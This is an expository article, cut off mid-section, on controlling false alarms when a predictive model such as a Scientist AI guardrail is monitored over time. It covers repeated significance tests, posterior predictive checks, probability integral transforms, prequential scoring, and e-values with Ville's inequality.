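# Controlling false alarms when a model continuously checks its own fit

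## Why repeated checks of a model produce false alarms

Model monitoring means comparing a working model's predictions with what then happens, and raising an alarm when the two stop agreeing. It belongs to sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with data arriving over time. The main difficulty is that a monitor that tests often enough will eventually raise an alarm about a sound model, while one strict enough to avoid this may miss a model that has gone badly wrong.

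### World models and misspecification

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to each thing that could happen next. Together these probabilities form its predictive distribution. For tomorrow's weather, the distribution might be 70% dry, 20% light rain and 10% heavy rain. A world model is a probabilistic model that represents how some part of the world works and so gives probabilities for many kinds of events in it.

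*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, which relies heavily on such a model, as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals of their own. Scientist AI combines a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that uses the theories to answer questions. Both represent uncertainty explicitly. The system could serve as a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts and blocks the action if that probability is too high.

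The predictions come from Bayes' rule. Each theory τ starts with a prior weight P(τ). After data z₁, …, zₙ, its posterior weight is proportional to

P(τ) × P_τ(z₁) × … × P_τ(zₙ),

so theories that gave high probability to what actually happened gain weight at the expense of the rest. The predictive distribution is the average of the theories' predictions, weighted by the posterior. If a theory that gives rain a 20% chance holds three quarters of the weight, and a theory that gives it 60% holds the remaining quarter, the forecast is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30%.

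When predictions are averaged across theories, the wrong theories can outweigh the right one, and nobody knows which one is right. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) therefore bounds the risk using a cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. If the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, the true probability of harm is no higher than the cautious theory's after enough observations. For other data, the paper proves a bound that uses a shortlist of plausible theories and holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The cutoff α for the shortlist has to be smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true theory.

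Both results require the model to include the true theory of how the data are produced. A model that leaves this theory out is misspecified. It gives the true theory zero prior weight, so no positive α meets the condition.

Suppose a model allows two theories about some failure, that it happens on 50% of occasions or on 90%, and gives them equal prior weight. The true rate is 70%. After 1,000 occasions with 700 failures, Bayes' rule puts the odds at about 10³¹ to 1 in favour of the 50% theory. The cautious theory is now the 50% theory as well, so the supposed upper bound on the risk is 20 percentage points below the true rate. The posterior doesn't reveal the error, because it has concentrated on one theory exactly as it would if that theory were correct. Counting the failures does reveal it, since 700 is more than twelve standard deviations above the 500 expected under the 50% theory.

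Bengio and colleagues remark that when the data are independent and no theory in the set is true, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth, a measure of how much worse a theory predicts the data than the truth would. Even the closest theory may still be far from the truth. Their experiment, a simulated game with ten possible actions, does not test this case because the 1,024 candidate descriptions of the game always included the correct one.

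LawZero published its formal safety case for Scientist AI in July 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires the model class to contain at least one correct causal model. The paper supports this by noting that theories can be written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so the class includes every known scientific model. This is a fair argument that the class contains a correct theory, but a weaker argument that the theory has any influence in practice, because the suggested prior shrinks exponentially with a theory's length and the trained system only approximates the posterior.

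They also require that the same mechanisms govern past and future events. The laws of physics plausibly stay the same, but the patterns a practical model learns, such as how customers respond to a price, often do not last.

The safety case states that the posterior can be wrong if these requirements fail, whether through misspecification, too little data or a bad prior. Its safety result holds relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, likewise describes a case that rests on assumptions and does not cover one-off honest mistakes. Someone therefore has to keep comparing the predictions with what happens.

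### What a single test promises

The standard tool for such a comparison is a significance test, which evaluates a claim called the null hypothesis. For a monitor, this claim is usually that the observations follow the model's predictive distribution. The test produces a p-value, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines as the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the analysis were true.

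Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance on each of 100 occasions, and the event happens 61 times. If the model is right, a count at least that far from 50 occurs about 3.5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.035. A monitor with the usual threshold of 0.05 raises an alarm.

That alarm may be a false alarm, or type I error, which is an alarm raised while the null hypothesis is true. A missed detection, or type II error, occurs when the null hypothesis is false but the test raises no alarm. The threshold of 0.05 caps the probability of a false alarm at 5% for a single test on an amount of data fixed in advance. It doesn't cap the probability of a missed detection, which depends on the size of the misfit and the amount of data. A low p-value also doesn't identify the cause, since a posterior based on too little data can predict badly even when the true theory is in its set.

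### Many tests, each on fresh data

Suppose a monitor checks a model once a day, using only that day's data, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over a year, the monitor will raise about 18 false alarms (365 × 0.05) even if the model has no fault. If the model does go wrong once a year and the monitor catches it with a single alarm, about 95% of the alarms are still false, and the people who receive them will learn to ignore them.

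A large model makes predictions about different subjects, over different horizons and for different groups of users, and a careful operator would want to test each separately. A hundred daily checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate, produce an average of about 1,825 false alarms a year. This average holds even if the checks share data and are therefore not independent, though the false alarms then cluster on certain days, with quiet weeks in between.

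The chance of having no false alarms at all does depend on whether the tests are independent. For n independent tests at the 5% level, that chance is 0.95ⁿ, which is 36% for 20 tests and about 1% for 90. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* gives the example of a study comparing the activity of twenty genes between patients and controls, where on average one gene will look significant by chance.

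### Many looks at one growing dataset

False alarms also accumulate when an operator runs a single test on all the data so far and updates it as new observations come in. There is only one hypothesis and one dataset, but each update is another chance for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

Medical statisticians met the problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to learn that a treatment works before the last patient's results are in. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe (1969), in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data*, set out to calculate how likely a significant result is within a given number of tests, such as 50, and whether the false alarm rate rises noticeably only after a very large number. They did this for binomial, normal and exponential data. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, later presented the classical figures for normal data to cancer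 researchers. These figures appear in the right-hand column below, beside those for independent tests, which are calculated as 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n tests.

| Number of tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm, each test on fresh data | Chance of at least one false alarm, all tests on one growing dataset (Pocock) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 10 | 40% | 19% |
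| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 50 | 92% | 32% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 53% |
| unlimited | 100% | 100% |

The inflation is noticeable at the second look. After that it grows more slowly than it would for separate tests, because successive looks share most of their data and tend to give the same result. Later simulations support the 1969 figures. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) repeated the binomial calculation with 10,000 simulated experiments and matched nearly all the 1969 values to the first significant figure. Patra and Jha simulated a study with two groups and 100 looks and found false positives in 37.6% of runs.

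To see why the last row has to be 100%, let each observation contribute a score that has mean 0 and variance 1 if the model is right, and let Sₙ be the sum of the first n scores. The usual test raises an alarm when |Sₙ|/√n exceeds 1.96. If the model is right, that happens about 5% of the time for any one n chosen beforehand.

Even if a model checks its fit only at n = 100, 10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, false alarms accumulate. Each check uses a hundred times as much data as the one before, so 99% of the data is new, and the correlation between the values of Sₙ/√n at successive checks is only 0.1. Each check is therefore nearly independent of the last and has close to a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. As the checks continue indefinitely, the chance of never raising one shrinks to zero.

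The same argument applies to any fixed threshold. Raising it from 1.96 to 3 or 5 standard deviations makes a false alarm less likely at each look, but one is still certain to occur eventually if the looks continue forever. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the sum keeps returning to a distance of about √(2n ln ln n) from zero, which eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √n. Because this distance outgrows √n extremely slowly, even 1,000 looks at the 1.96 threshold bring the probability of a false alarm only to 53%.

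The textbook *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes anyone who stops at the first p-value below the threshold as "predestined to make a type-I error". It also warns that the data alone may not show whether someone stopped this way. For example, a p-value of 0.04 in an alarm log looks the same whether it came from the first check or the ten-thousandth.

Repeated checks cause too many false alarms even when a monitor runs for a limited time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on online experiments, simulated normal data with no effect present and tested them continuously. By 10,000 observations, which a busy system can collect in minutes, the false-alarm rate was more than twice its nominal level even under the mildest of the stopping policies compared.

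### Why a stricter threshold is not enough

Requiring stronger evidence at each test controls false alarms when the number of tests is small and known. *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis of trial data* (Gluud and Thorlund, 2025) credits McPherson with putting this correction in a form that doctors could use: with ten tests, a threshold of 1.07% instead of 5% brings the overall false-alarm rate back to 5%. Pocock lists thresholds of 1.58% for five tests and 0.75% for twenty, and notes that the number of tests must be decided in advance. A monitor with no planned end has no such number, and the permitted threshold falls toward zero as the number of tests grows without limit.

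A stricter threshold also leads to more missed detections. Pocock illustrates his method with a trial of two drug combinations against lymphoma, with five planned looks. At the last look, 31 of 59 patients had responded to one combination and 23 of 67 to the other. The p-value of about 0.04 would have counted as significant if this had been the trial's only test, but it was above the threshold of 0.0158, and Pocock called the apparent advantage interesting but inconclusive.

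A deployed model needs so many checks that a threshold strict enough to prevent false alarms also makes real drift very hard to detect. Suppose the operator again runs a hundred checks a day and wants at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in a year. Dividing 5% equally among 36,500 tests gives each a threshold of about 0.0000014, or 4.8 standard deviations instead of 1.96. Suppose also that each check covers 100 forecasts a day in which the model gives an event a 50% chance, and that the true frequency for one check drifts to 60%. That check would detect the drift on roughly every second day at the 5% threshold, but only on about one day in 500 at the strict threshold. If the frequency drifts only to 55%, the average wait at the strict threshold is about 46 years.

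Pooling the data reveals the drift much sooner. If events occur 55% of the time, their total over a month of 3,000 forecasts is about 5.5 standard deviations from what the model predicts, enough to exceed even the strict threshold. The daily checks miss the drift because each one ignores the data from earlier days. A pooled test keeps that data, but it is repeated as the dataset grows, so its false-alarm rate rises with every update.

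So a usable monitor must keep false alarms below a stated limit over its whole working life, however often anyone looks and without needing the number of looks fixed in advance. It must also let evidence accumulate, so that a real misfit, including a small one that persists, leads to an alarm while there is still time to act.

The first aim is attainable. In Patra and Jha's simulation, the unadjusted test gave false positives in 37.6% of studies, while a procedure built on e-values, a measure of evidence that stays valid under repeated checks, gave them in 2.2%. But a monitor that never raised an alarm would have no false positives, so it is harder to keep the rate that low and still detect the drift from 50% to 55% within weeks.

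## Turning predictions into statistics that can be tested over time

Before a monitor can accumulate evidence about a model's fit, it has to turn each outcome into a number whose statistical properties are known if the model is right. The most common check of a Bayesian model doesn't produce such a number because it uses the same data to fit and test the model.

### Posterior predictive checks

A posterior predictive check compares the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. The analyst first fits the model, which gives a posterior distribution over its parameters (unknown quantities such as a failure rate). The analyst then draws many sets of parameter values from the posterior and uses each set to simulate a replicated dataset as large as the real one. A statistic, such as the mean or the largest value, is calculated for the real data and for every replicate. The posterior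 predictive p-value is the share of replicates whose statistic is at least as large as the real data's. A value close to 0 or 1 suggests that the model can't reproduce this feature of the data.

*Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values* (Hjort, Dahl and Steinbakk, 2005) discusses a textbook example that uses Simon Newcomb's 66 measurements of the speed of light from 1882. The textbook fitted a normal distribution and checked whether the middle of the data was more lopsided than the model allows. It reported a p-value of 0.26 (a longer simulation gives 0.208) and concluded that chance could easily explain the asymmetry. Hjort and colleagues object that nobody can tell from this number whether the data are surprising. Ordinary p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right, but posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster near one half, so a value of 0.2 or lower may occur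 less than 20% of the time.

The p-values cluster near 0.5 because the model has already been fitted to the data it is checked against. Suppose a model assumes that a machine fails at one fixed but unknown rate, and the machine fails on 700 of 1,000 occasions. Fitting moves the rate to about 70%, so replicate datasets simulated from the fitted model contain about 700 failures on average. Roughly half contain at least 700, which makes the p-value about 0.5. The p-value would be the same if 200 of the failures came in the first 500 occasions and 500 in the last 500, a pattern that a fixed rate would almost never produce. Counting only the failures in the last 500 occasions would expose the fault, since the replicates average about 350 there and practically none reach 500, but the analyst has to think of using that statistic.

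Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through a case with an exact formula. The model says that the data come from a normal distribution with known variance σ² and unknown mean, and the prior for the mean is normal with centre μ₀ and variance σ₀². If the statistic is the average ȳ of n observations, the p-value is

p = 1 − Φ( (1 − ρ)(ȳ − μ₀) / √((1 + ρ)σ²/n) ), with ρ = σ₀² / (σ₀² + σ²/n),

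where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. As n grows, ρ approaches 1 and the numerator shrinks faster than the denominator, so p approaches one half. Even ten observations can be enough. With σ = 1, σ₀ = 5 and μ₀ = 0, an average of 5 gives p = 0.48 and an average of −5 gives p = 0.52. The limit is the same if the data really come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean at all.

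*Joint p-Values for Higher-Powered Bayesian Model Checking with Frequentist Guarantees* (Cademartori, 2023) gives a more general argument. If the model is right, a p-value calculated from a single posterior draw of the parameters is uniform between 0 and 1. The posterior predictive p-value averages such p-values over the whole posterior, so it varies less and bunches around 0.5. Cademartori argues that this bunching tends to get worse as analysts add parameters to a model. False alarms stay limited because a posterior predictive p-value falls below any threshold α at most 2α of the time. The greater danger is a missed detection, especially in the large, flexible models that most need checking.

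### Repairs and their costs

One way to correct a posterior predictive p-value is to compare it with the p-values that the model produces on simulated data. Hjort and colleagues draw a parameter value from the prior, simulate a dataset from it, fit the model to that dataset and calculate its posterior predictive p-value. They repeat this many times and report the share of simulated p-values that are no larger than the one from the real data. This share is uniformly distributed if the model is right. The method requires a new fit for every simulated dataset, which can be impractical for a complex model. The result also depends heavily on the prior, so an analyst who chose a vague prior for convenience will compare the real data with datasets that nobody would expect.

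Calibration makes a p-value interpretable but can't add information to it. Moran and colleagues show that in the normal example the calibrated p-values are uniform whether the data are normal or Cauchy. If the original p-value does respond to a misfit, calibration can reveal that response.

A second repair is to fit the model to one part of the data and compare the replicates with the rest. Moran and colleagues call this a holdout predictive check. They tested it on simulated datasets of 1,000 observations. Each observation had six measurements that depended on two hidden factors, partly through square and sine functions, but the fitted model allowed only straight-line relationships. The posterior predictive check rejected this wrong model in 12.6% of runs, and the holdout check rejected it in 63.2%. The comparison is not exact, because the holdout p-values weren't perfectly uniform in a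 companion experiment where the model was right, but that is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap.

Splitting leaves less data for the fit and for the test, and the result depends on the particular split. A single split also misses some misfits. In *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, Li and Huggins (2022) analyse a normal model with an unknown mean and an assumed standard deviation, again using the average as the statistic. In large datasets, a test at the 5% level rejects the model with probability 2Φ(−1.96/r), where r is the true standard deviation divided by the assumed one. This probability is 33% if the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one, but about 0.01% if it is half, however much data the analyst collects. They propose combining p-values from several splits, which detects subtle faults better in large datasets, although a single split works better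 in small ones.

The third repair leaves out one observation at a time and uses the probability integral transform, or PIT. The PIT of an outcome is the model's predicted probability of a value no larger than the one observed. If a forecast gives an 80% chance that the temperature will be at most 20 degrees, and it turns out to be 20, the PIT is 0.8. PITs from correct forecasts of a continuous quantity are uniform between 0 and 1, so a tenth fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

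To get leave-one-out PITs, the analyst predicts each observation with a model fitted to all the others. Refitting the model each time takes one fit per observation, but importance sampling can usually avoid this by reweighting the parameter draws from a single fit to the full data.

Leave-one-out PITs are still not independent, because each observation helps to predict every other. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) shows that this dependence weakens with more data and strengthens with more flexible models. Standard tests of uniformity assume independence, so they can reject too rarely. In six simulated settings with a suitable model and 5,000 runs each, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected at most 0.2% of the time instead of the intended 5%. A test that Tesso and Vehtari designed to tolerate dependence rejected between 4.7% and 5.2% of the time.

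These methods suit a finished dataset better than a stream. With leave-one-out prediction, for example, each new observation changes the prediction for every earlier observation, so a monitor would have to recalculate all its earlier predictions each time.

### Checking one step ahead

Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, described the prequential approach, which is well suited to streaming data. The name combines "predictive" and "sequential". At each step, the model predicts the next outcome from the data so far. When the outcome arrives, the monitor scores the forecast before the model updates.

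Each forecast is made without using the outcome it is tested against. Outcomes also influence only later forecasts, so the third outcome may help to predict the eighth, but not the reverse. Later data therefore never alter a score that the monitor has already recorded. In *Fundamentals of Prequential Analysis*, Dawid contrasts this one-way influence with cross-validation, which includes leave-one-out checks.

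If the score is the PIT, its behaviour under a correct model follows from a short proof. Let Fᵢ(x) be the model's probability, given all earlier outcomes, that outcome Xᵢ will be no larger than x. The PIT is Uᵢ = Fᵢ(Xᵢ). For a continuous outcome and any number u between 0 and 1,

P(Uᵢ ≤ u | past) = P(Xᵢ ≤ Fᵢ⁻¹(u) | past) = Fᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(u)) = u.

So Uᵢ is uniform whatever happened before. Since the past determines all the earlier PITs, knowing them doesn't help predict Uᵢ, so the PITs are also independent. For example, the chance that three PITs in a row exceed 0.9 is 0.1³, or one in a thousand, for any correct model of any continuous quantity. This holds even when the outcomes themselves depend on one another and follow a different distribution each day.

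The proof also covers a model that keeps learning. A Bayesian model with many theories defines a single joint distribution for the whole sequence of outcomes, the average of the theories' distributions weighted by the prior. Updating the posterior means conditioning this joint distribution on the outcomes so far, and each new forecast is the resulting conditional distribution Fᵢ.

This result holds under the model's own distribution, which includes the prior. Suppose observations are normal with standard deviation 1 around an unknown mean, and the prior for that mean is normal with centre 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that the true mean is 3 and, for simplicity, that every observation is exactly 3. The first PIT is 0.98, the second 0.89, the third 0.81 and the tenth 0.61. The forecasts improve as data arrive, but the early ones are poor because the prior made a mean of 3 very unlikely.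 A run of high PITs at the start can therefore point to a bad prior even if the model includes the true theory.

The calculation uses only the forecasts the model issued and the outcomes that followed, so it also applies to a trained system that approximates the posterior. In that case, the PITs reflect approximation error as well as misspecification.

### Discrete outcomes, longer horizons and many dimensions

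The proof that the PIT is uniform needs a continuous outcome, because the cumulative probability of a discrete one rises in jumps. If a forecast gives rain a 30% chance and dry is ordered before rain, the PIT can only be 0.7 or 1. The usual solution is to pick a random point within the jump. The monitor draws a number uniformly between 0 and 0.7 on a dry day, and between 0.7 and 1 on a rainy day. If the forecast is right, the result is uniform again. The added randomness weakens the check somewhat, and two monitors run on the same data will record different values.

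For yes-or-no outcomes, Dawid describes a statistic that needs no extra randomness. If pᵢ is the predicted probability of an event and xᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

Z = Σ(xᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

approximately follows a standard normal distribution after many forecasts if the probabilities are right. Suppose a model issues 100 forecasts of 30% and 100 forecasts of 60%. It predicts 90 events, with a standard deviation of √45, or about 6.7. If 110 events occur, Z is about 3. This makes a good test at one planned moment, though a monitor that recalculates Z after every outcome runs into the problem of repeated looks again.

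Forecasts several steps ahead lose this independence because successive forecasts overlap. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid says that good theory seems to require one-step-ahead forecasts, and that forecasting a week ahead every day makes the results depend on further assumptions. Suppose a price moves by an independent random amount each day. The error of a seven-day forecast is then the sum of seven daily moves. The next day's forecast shares six of them, so the two errors have a correlation of 6/7. Each PIT is still uniform, but a single large move pushes seven PITs in a row in the same direction. Using only every seventh forecast restores independence, but it takes seven times as long to collect the same number of scores. The monitor can also keep seven separate streams, one for each starting day, but these streams depend on one another.

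An outcome with many dimensions has no natural order from small to large, but the monitor can treat its components as a sequence. For a forecast of temperature and wind speed, it calculates the PIT of the temperature, then the PIT of the wind speed given the temperature that occurred. The same proof shows that both are uniform and independent if the model is right. This works for a handful of components, but an image with a million pixels would yield a million PITs, few of them informative. The monitor can instead reduce each outcome to one summary, such as how improbable it was under the model, and find the PIT of that summary by simulating from the forecast. The resulting number is easy to track, but it can't reveal faults that don't affect the summary.

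### Reading a PIT histogram

A histogram of PITs is flat, apart from random variation, if the forecasts are right. Other shapes suggest particular faults, and *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) lists three. A U shape means the forecasts are too narrow, so outcomes land in the tails too often. A hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope means they are biased in one direction. The table gives calculated shares for forecasts that are always normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

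| What the outcomes really do | PITs below 0.1 | PITs from 0.4 to 0.6 | PITs above 0.9 | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match the forecast | 10% | 20% | 10% | Flat |
| Spread twice as widely | 26% | 10% | 26% | U |
| Spread half as widely | 0.5% | 39% | 0.5% | Hump |
| Average 0.5 higher | 4% | 18% | 22% | Upward slope |

A flat histogram is necessary for a correct model but not sufficient. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) shows this with simulated weather. Each day, the state of the atmosphere is a number μ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the outcome is normal with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and predicts that outcome distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and predicts a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every day. Over 10,000 days, both produced flat histograms.

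The climatological forecast is correct for the days as a group but not for individual days. Its PITs average 0.72 on days when μ is 1 and 0.28 on days when μ is −1, and these high and low values cancel in the overall histogram. Whether this is a fault depends on what the forecaster could have known, since no one could do better without information about μ.

Another simulated forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One predicts 0.5 too high, one predicts 0.5 too low, and one gives too wide a range. Every forecast is faulty, yet the overall distribution of the PITs differs from uniform by at most 0.0032. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need on the order of 100,000 outcomes to detect so small a difference.

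The same can happen to a guardrail. If it predicts a 1% chance of harm for every request, and 1% of all requests cause harm, it passes an overall check. The true rate could still be 10% for one kind of request and close to zero for the others.

To find such faults, a monitor has to group the scores by something known before the outcome, such as the type of request, the season or the forecast itself. Dawid allows any computable rule that selects occasions using earlier outcomes and forecasts. For instance, a rule could select each day that follows two rainy days and has a forecast chance of rain below 50%. If the model is right, the scores in every such group behave as they do overall. No grouping can expose a fault that depends on something nobody recorded, and each group adds another check that can raise a false alarm.

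A histogram also discards the order of the PITs. PITs that are low all winter and high all summer can produce a flat histogram, even though a correct model would produce independent PITs. *Bayesian model criticism using uniform parametrization checks* (Covington and Miller, 2025) tests similar uniform values for both uniformity and dependence. If a time series model lets each observation depend only on the previous one, dependence between uniform values two steps apart suggests that the model uses too few past observations. Dependence between the uniform values and the date suggests an unmodelled trend or change in spread.

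### A wrong model and a changed one

A monitor can test whether the model is correct, which for continuous outcomes means testing whether the PITs are independent and uniform, or it can test whether the model's fit has changed since deployment. Farran's PITMonitor tests for change. Its null hypothesis is that the PITs are independent draws from one distribution, uniform or not, so a model with a constant fault satisfies it just as a correct model does.

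Suppose a delivery company's model predicts that each delivery will take 30 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. From the first day, deliveries average 32.5 minutes with the same standard deviation, so the model's histogram slopes upward, as in the last row of the table. Given enough deliveries, a good test of uniformity will raise an alarm, but a test for change won't detect the error because the slope is the same every month.

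The company then opens a second depot, and the average falls to 30 minutes. The model is now right for the first time, but its fit has changed, so the test for change should raise an alarm even though the fit has improved. If roadworks later push the average to 35 minutes, the model is wrong and its fit has changed again. The world can also change without affecting the fit. If the model accounts for traffic correctly, its PITs will stay uniform even if the number of cars on the road doubles.

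The right test depends on how people use the forecasts. A guardrail needs the test of correctness, because a model that has always understated the risk is dangerous even if its errors are steady. The delivery company may already know about the 2.5 minutes and add them to the times it quotes customers. It would then prefer a test that detects changes, including the improvement after the second depot opens, because from then on the added minutes make every quote too long.

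A test for change can raise a false alarm while the model is still learning. In the earlier example, the PITs fell from 0.98 to 0.61 over ten observations because the model's estimate of the mean was moving toward the true value, while the process behind the data stayed the same. Starting the test once the forecasts have settled makes such false alarms less likely, but leaves the early period unmonitored.

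## Betting against the model: e-values and anytime-valid tests

One way to test a bookmaker's odds is to bet against them. If the odds are right, no strategy makes money on average, so a gambler who turns 1 dollar into 100 has either been very lucky or found a fault in the odds. An anytime-valid test, whose error guarantee holds however often people check the results and whenever they stop, applies the same idea to a model. The model's predictive distribution sets the odds, and the gambler's wealth measures the evidence against the model.

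The payoff from a single bet of 1 is an e-value. In general, an e-value for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes the bet as a game between Forecaster, who announces probabilities for the next outcome, and Skeptic, who may buy any nonnegative payoff for its expected value under those probabilities. Skeptic can lose no more than the stake. Large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis, as small p-values are.

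The basic e-value is a likelihood ratio. Suppose the model gives outcome x the probability p(x), the gambler gives it q(x), and the bet pays q(x)/p(x). Under the model, the expected payoff is the sum of p(x) × q(x)/p(x) over all outcomes, which is the sum of q(x), or 1. A bet with this expected payoff is fair. Conversely, any fair bet with a nonnegative payoff E(x) defines a rival model q(x) = E(x) × p(x), even if the gambler did not have one in mind.

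### A bet on missed intervals

Suppose a model issues a 90% prediction interval every day, from the 5th to the 95th percentile of its forecast. An outcome misses the interval if its PIT is below 0.05 or above 0.95. If the model is right and the outcome is continuous, each outcome has a 10% chance of missing its interval, whatever happened before.

The gambler suspects that the intervals are too narrow and bets that they miss 20% of the time. Each miss multiplies the gambler's wealth by 0.2/0.1 = 2, and each hit multiplies it by 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. The bet is fair if the model is right, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Starting from 1 and staking everything each day, the gambler might see this:

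| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | miss | hit | hit | miss | hit | hit | hit | hit | miss | hit |
| Wealth | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.58 | 3.16 | 2.81 | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.97 | 3.95 | 3.51 |

After m misses and h hits, the wealth is 2ᵐ × (8/9)ʰ, regardless of their order. Three misses in ten days raise it to only 3.51, which is weak evidence against the model. If the same ten-day pattern repeats, the wealth passes 100 on day 34, after 11 misses. If 10 of the first 100 intervals miss, as the model predicts, the wealth falls to about 0.03.

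A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This claim needs a proof because repeated significance tests with a fixed threshold have no such limit.

### Ville's inequality

The proof uses a stopping time, a rule for when to stop that depends only on what has happened so far. Stopping at the second miss qualifies, but stopping just before the wealth starts to fall does not, because it requires knowing the future.

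A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, equals its present value. For a supermartingale, the expected next value is at most the present value. A test supermartingale is one that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. The gambler's wealth is a martingale if each interval has exactly a 10% chance of missing, given the past. If the chance is only 5%, the expected multiplier is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 8/9, or about 0.94, so the wealth is a supermartingale. The same bet therefore tests the broader hypothesis that no interval has more than a 10% chance of missing, given the past.

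Ville's inequality applies to any test supermartingale W and any α between 0 and 1:

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/α at some time t) ≤ α.

To prove it, let the gambler stop playing as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, and otherwise on day n. Let T be the first day on which the wealth reaches 1/α. The expected wealth never rises from one day to the next, either while the gambler plays or after stopping, so the expected final wealth is at most 1. The final wealth is at least 1/α whenever T ≤ n and is never negative in the other cases. So

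1 ≥ expected final wealth ≥ (1/α) × P(T ≤ n),

which gives P(T ≤ n) ≤ α. This holds for every n, however large, so the chance of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α. For a lifetime false-alarm probability of 1%, the monitor should raise an alarm at a wealth of 100, and for 5%, at 20. *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, by Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), reads the inequality in the same way for a deployed classifier, as a limit on the chance of ever wrongly declaring it miscalibrated.

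In the interval example, the true false-alarm probability is a little below the limit because the wealth jumps past 100 instead of landing on it. Only a miss can push the wealth over the threshold, so it is between 100 and 200 when the alarm comes. If the model is right and no alarm ever comes, the wealth shrinks to zero. The average wealth over both cases must be 1, so the chance of a false alarm is between 0.5% and 1%.

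An e-process is a running measure of evidence whose value at any stopping time is an e-value. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, because no stopping rule can make a fair or unfavourable game favourable. Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes, since its proof only requires the expected value at a stopping time to be at most 1.

When the null hypothesis includes many distributions, an e-process need not be a supermartingale. The gambler plays a separate game against each distribution and counts only the lowest wealth among them. If one of these distributions is true, the lowest wealth is no larger than the wealth in the game against that distribution, so the expected lowest wealth at any stopping time is at most 1. Ramdas and colleagues point out in their survey that this matters for very broad hypotheses such as exchangeability, which says that the data have the same joint distribution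 in every order. No supermartingale that uses all the data can grow against exchangeability, but an e-process can.

### From Ville and Wald to e-values

Jean Ville proved the inequality in his 1939 thesis, which used betting strategies to criticise Richard von Mises's definition of randomness. Abraham Wald turned the same mathematics into a practical method in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every observation and stops once the ratio crosses an upper or lower threshold.

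*Hypothesis testing with e-values* illustrates Wald's test with a coin that gives heads either 50% or 60% of the time. Each head multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.2 and each tail by 0.8. The test rejects the fair coin if the ratio reaches 20 and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.05, which keeps both kinds of error below 5%. The best test with a fixed number of tosses needs 280 to achieve the same error rates. In 10,000 simulated runs, Wald's test needed an average of 138 tosses when the coin was fair and 139 when it gave 60% heads. The saving is smaller if the true probability of heads lies between 50% and 60%. For a coin with 55% heads, the average rose to about 235 tosses, and both tests rejected the fair coin roughly half the time.

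Wald's test ends by either accepting or rejecting the model. A monitor has to keep checking a model that looks sound, so it drops the lower threshold and never accepts. Herbert Robbins and his colleagues studied such open-ended tests in the 1960s and 1970s. Their work remained a small niche until about 2017, when methods appeared for null hypotheses that include many distributions. Several groups then developed the same ideas under different names, such as betting scores and test martingales. In 2020, five of the researchers agreed to use the term "e-value".

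### Why good anytime-valid tests are bets

A method is admissible if no other valid method is always at least as good and sometimes better. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) proved in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that when the null hypothesis is a single distribution, an e-process is admissible exactly when it is a nonnegative martingale with an expected starting value of 1.

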